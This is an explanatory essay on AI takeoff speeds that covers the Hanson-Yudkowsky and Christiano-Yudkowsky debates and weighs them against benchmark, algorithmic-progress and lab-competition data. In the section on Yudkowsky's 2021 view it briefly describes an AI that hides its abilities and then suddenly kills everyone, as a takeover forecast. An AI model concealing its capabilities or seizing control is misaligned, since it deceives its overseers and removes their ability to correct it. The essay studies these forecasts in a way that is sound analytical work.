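Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* also records a second, live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected an AI revolution to resemble the Industrial Revolution. Many people would invent many things over decades, each invention would help with the next, and nobody could name the moment when it happened. Yudkowsky expected one group's AI to become vastly superhuman in a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

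How fast growth happens and where it happens are separate questions. A whole economy could double every month with thousands of companies sharing in the growth, or one laboratory could pull ahead while the economy barely grew. Hanson and Yudkowsky's book of their debate opens with Hanson's posts about UberTool, an imaginary company that uses its own tools to make better ones, and Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who had tried something similar. Engelbart's laboratory invented the computer mouse but didn't outgrow the computer industry, because other people could use its ideas too.

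How far a leader can get ahead depends on how quickly it improves and how soon others catch up. If rivals always reach the leader's current level three months later, its lead is as follows:

| Leader's doubling time | Leader's ability compared with its rivals |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.09 times |
| 1 year | 1.19 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 1 week | about 8,000 times |

A three-month delay would matter little at the speeds Hanson had in mind but would be decisive at Yudkowsky's, so each man's view of the leader's advantage follows partly from his view of the speed. Hanson could still avoid the result in the last row if rivals also learned faster, either by stealing the program or by asking the leader's own AI for help.

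Hanson also expected AI to start with brain emulations. This now looks unlikely, because machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain scanning, but the argument about small steps doesn't depend on it.

### How fast a "slow" takeoff can be

Ten years later, in *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) proposed making the disagreement measurable by defining a slow takeoff in terms of world economic growth. He expected a slow takeoff, in which world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. An eight-year doubling would also come before the first two-year doubling.

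His main reason was that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI before the most powerful one. The slightly worse AI will affect the world almost as much. He thought the historical record supported this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

Many readers have misunderstood the word "slow". According to AI Impacts, Bostrom used it for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries, "moderate" for one that lasts months or years, and "fast" for one that lasts minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff can fit what Bostrom called "moderate", and can even end in a finite-time singularity. The table applies the halving series to world output, counting back from the date when the formula reaches infinity.

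| Time output takes to double | Average growth per year | Doubling begins | Doubling ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 9% | 16 years before | 8 years before |
| 4 years | 19% | 8 years before | 4 years before |
| 2 years | 41% | 4 years before | 2 years before |
| 1 year | 100% | 2 years before | 1 year before |
| 6 months | 300% | 1 year before | 6 months before |

The four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling begins, so this counts as a slow takeoff. About eight years would pass between the start of obviously strange growth and the point where the formula ends. By the same test, a takeoff is fast if growth goes from about 3 per cent a year to 100 per cent or more without several years in between.

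Under this definition, slow and fast takeoffs differ in how much warning people would get. In a slow takeoff, governments and companies would first see weaker AI systems transform the economy and could learn from those systems' failures. In a fast takeoff, any safety method would have to work without that experience. Christiano wasn't certain which to expect, and gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

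### Apes, bombs and missing sales departments

Yudkowsky rejected the economic test when he debated Christiano in late 2021. He expected ordinary growth of about 5 per cent a year to continue until an AI suddenly killed everyone. Regulation might keep useful but imperfect systems, such as self-driving cars, off the market until it was too late for them to affect output. A dangerous AI might also hide its abilities. In either case, AI could improve quite smoothly without any unusual change in the economic figures.

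He also argued that progress can be smooth on one measure and sudden on another. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper, but when it goes from 66 to 200 at the same growth rate, society changes completely.

His favourite example was the difference between chimpanzees and people. An earlier step from monkeys to chimpanzees had multiplied the number of neurons by about four without much consequence, but a similar step to humans led to mathematics and nuclear weapons. That second step took about seven million of the roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. If AI research, which began in the mid-1950s, crossed the same gap in the same proportion of its history, it would take about a year.

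Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build technology, so simple changes that would have greatly improved those abilities had not yet occurred. Astral Codex Ten compares this with a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department, and whose sales jump overnight when it finally does. AI companies, by contrast, constantly look for useful abilities and would already have made any easy change that improved those abilities tenfold.

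This answer works well for abilities that companies can measure and sell. It works less well for abilities that nobody knew to look for, and Yudkowsky replied that human generality had arisen by accident in this way. But he conceded that progress should look at least somewhat different when people aim for generality, which makes his analogy much weaker.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Suppose *k*, the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to, rises a little with each new model until it passes 1. The process then no longer fades out, so a steady change in the machine can produce an abrupt change in how far the process eventually goes, as Yudkowsky believed. But the speed changes only slightly at first. Christiano's argument therefore makes a sudden acceleration less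 likely, but it doesn't show that people would notice when they had passed the point of no return.

### Predictions to test

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky made forecasts about today's measurements, but their arguments imply different things about them.

| Measurement | If progress comes in snaps | If progress comes in small steps |
|---|---|---|
| Size of individual advances | A few account for most of the gain | Many contribute and none dominates |
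| Overall ability of the best AI | Long flat stretches and large jumps | A fairly steady rise |
| Position of the leading developer | Sometimes far ahead | Usually close to its rivals |
| World output | Little warning | Doubling times shorten over years |

Smooth progress so far is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it might seem from the table, because he expected people to spend a long time adding computers and changing the code before the decisive breakthrough. The record is evidence for or against his claim about how AI research advances, but not his claim about what happens after a machine takes over that research.

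### A few large advances or many small ones?

The NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition, is one of the few cases where people have recorded each step of progress. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) shows that the first nine improvements cut the time from 45 minutes to 7.8 minutes. The largest improvement, which combined several changes to the model's design, cut the time by about a third.

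By early 2026 the record training time was 96.8 seconds. *Aster* (2026) describes how an AI system of that name cut it to 95.2 seconds, a gain of 1.6 per cent. Two earlier AI systems had cut the time by 0.9 and 1.3 per cent. Halving the time again would take about 42 more gains of Aster's size. In all, contestants have made training 28 times as fast, mostly in small steps like those Hanson described.

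But the competition keeps the model small, and some ideas are worth much more in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), the study that Tadepalli described, found that most individual innovations saved less than half the computation in a small model. Together, the innovations made training 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

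Gundlach and colleagues then compared designs at several sizes. The older design, the LSTM, reads text one piece at a time. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, lets a model relate all the pieces to one another at once. A modern transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's computation to reach an easy target and about 1/29 to reach a harder one. If these trends hold for the larger training runs of 2023, the switch to transformers alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 350.

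The current version of the paper puts the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 3,360-fold, about half the figure Tadepalli cited. That is almost twelve doublings. The switch to transformers accounts for more than eight of them, and a better way of dividing computation between model size and the amount of training text accounts for nearly two. All the other innovations together account for between one and two.

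The best recent evidence on the size of individual advances favours Yudkowsky. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest". But the transformer didn't cause a takeoff in 2017. Its advantage grew over the following years as companies could afford larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a sudden leap in the quality of algorithms would likewise bring only limited gains until there was enough computing power to exploit it. A resource overhang would remove this delay, since developers could immediately try the new method at full size.

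The result is very uncertain. The largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained for it had 29 million parameters, and their extrapolation to 2023 goes far beyond that scale. An earlier estimate, 22,000-fold, was 6.5 times their total.

Better training text may explain part of the difference. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired model designs with text collections, both from 2019 to 2025. On what they call a naive reading of their results, most progress between 2019 and 2024 came from better data, and much less came from better models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also names data quality and a handful of inventions that help at large scale as possible sources of most measured gains. Filtering text is incremental work, so this part of the record fits Hanson's view better.

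Yudkowsky had told Christiano that transformative AI would come from discovering the right idea, as the Wright brothers did, rather than from making an existing system larger. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens (2026) found that greater training computation explained 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance at the frontier, where computation grew about 5,000-fold in his data. This is evidence that no company has had a decisive private method. We can infer less from it about ideas like the transformer, which can't explain differences between companies because every company uses them.

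Even the steady pace of algorithmic progress may be partly an illusion. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models improves by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* looks at three well-known estimates in which the required computation halves every six to eight months. Two of them concern the computation needed to train a model and the third the computation needed to run one, so they confirm one another less than they seem to.

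### Is measured progress smooth?

Measures of what AI can do avoid some of these problems. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, publishes the scores of individual models, and the latest score in the table comes from its *Data Insights*.

| Model | Released | Score | Points a year since previous row |
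|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 26 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | about 12 |

The third row stands out. OpenAI's o1 was among the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, had already scored 6.6 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in September 2024, less than three months after Sonnet came out. Models without reasoning were gaining about 6 points a year, so this was roughly a year's progress at once. The best score has since risen almost linearly, at 14 points a year.

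Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, including a finite-time singularity, to the earlier part of the record and checked how well each predicted the rest. On the Capabilities Index, a mathematics index and METR's time horizons, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models had jumped ahead and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On a fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, progress had not accelerated.

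Yudkowsky could fairly claim the arrival of reasoning models as a breakthrough, since one change in method brought a jump and then faster progress. But human researchers made the change, and the jump was worth about a year of progress rather than a century. The two years of steady gains that followed fit his account less well, because he expected progress to be either easy or very hard. His best reply is that developers kept adding computing power during those years, which he had named as a source of slow improvement.

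Progress can be fast even when it appears as a straight line on this index. If doubling the efficiency of algorithms is worth about 4.5 points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, then 14 points a year is equivalent to about three doublings a year, or an eightfold to ninefold gain. This is exponential growth, much faster than the two-year doubling Hanson proposed, although he was talking about the economy, not AI models.

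METR's time horizons, the task lengths that Tadepalli used, look more like acceleration. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A finite-time singularity would produce falling doubling times, but so would a single change of slope in 2024, because the shorter periods contain a larger share of reasoning models. METR can't easily distinguish the two by measuring newer systems, since it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks.

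Both measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI notes that it is easy to train models in these fields because a computer can check the answers automatically, and that progress in other fields may not have sped up as much.

A single test can also make steady progress look like a leap. In the statistical model behind Epoch AI's mathematics index, a system's chance of answering a question follows an S-shaped curve as its ability rises past the question's difficulty. Suppose ability rises by one unit every three months, and all the questions on a test are equally hard. Scores taken every six months might then be 2, 12, 50, 88 and 98 per cent. The test would go from hopeless to nearly solved within two years, with most of the change in the middle year, even though ability rose at a constant rate. Sudden success on one hard benchmark is therefore poor evidence of a sudden takeoff.

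The positions of the leading companies look more like Hanson's world. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. At 14 points a year, OpenAI's two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July, a level that OpenAI's best model had passed in March. Among released models, no developer has kept a breakthrough to itself for long, though companies may have stronger models that they have not released.

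By Christiano's economic test, neither a slow nor a fast takeoff has happened yet, because world output has not doubled within any eight-year period, let alone a four-year one. A long period without faster growth would also fit Yudkowsky's forecast, because he expected no economic warning before a takeoff.

A newer sign is how much work researchers hand over to AI. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. If such use sped up research in proportion, the Capabilities Index should soon start rising much faster, but it had not done so by September. Hanson would explain this by saying that writing code was never the main expense and that researchers still have to wait for their experiments. But a model released in September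 reflects work from months earlier, when the researchers used agents far less, so any large effect would appear only in later models.
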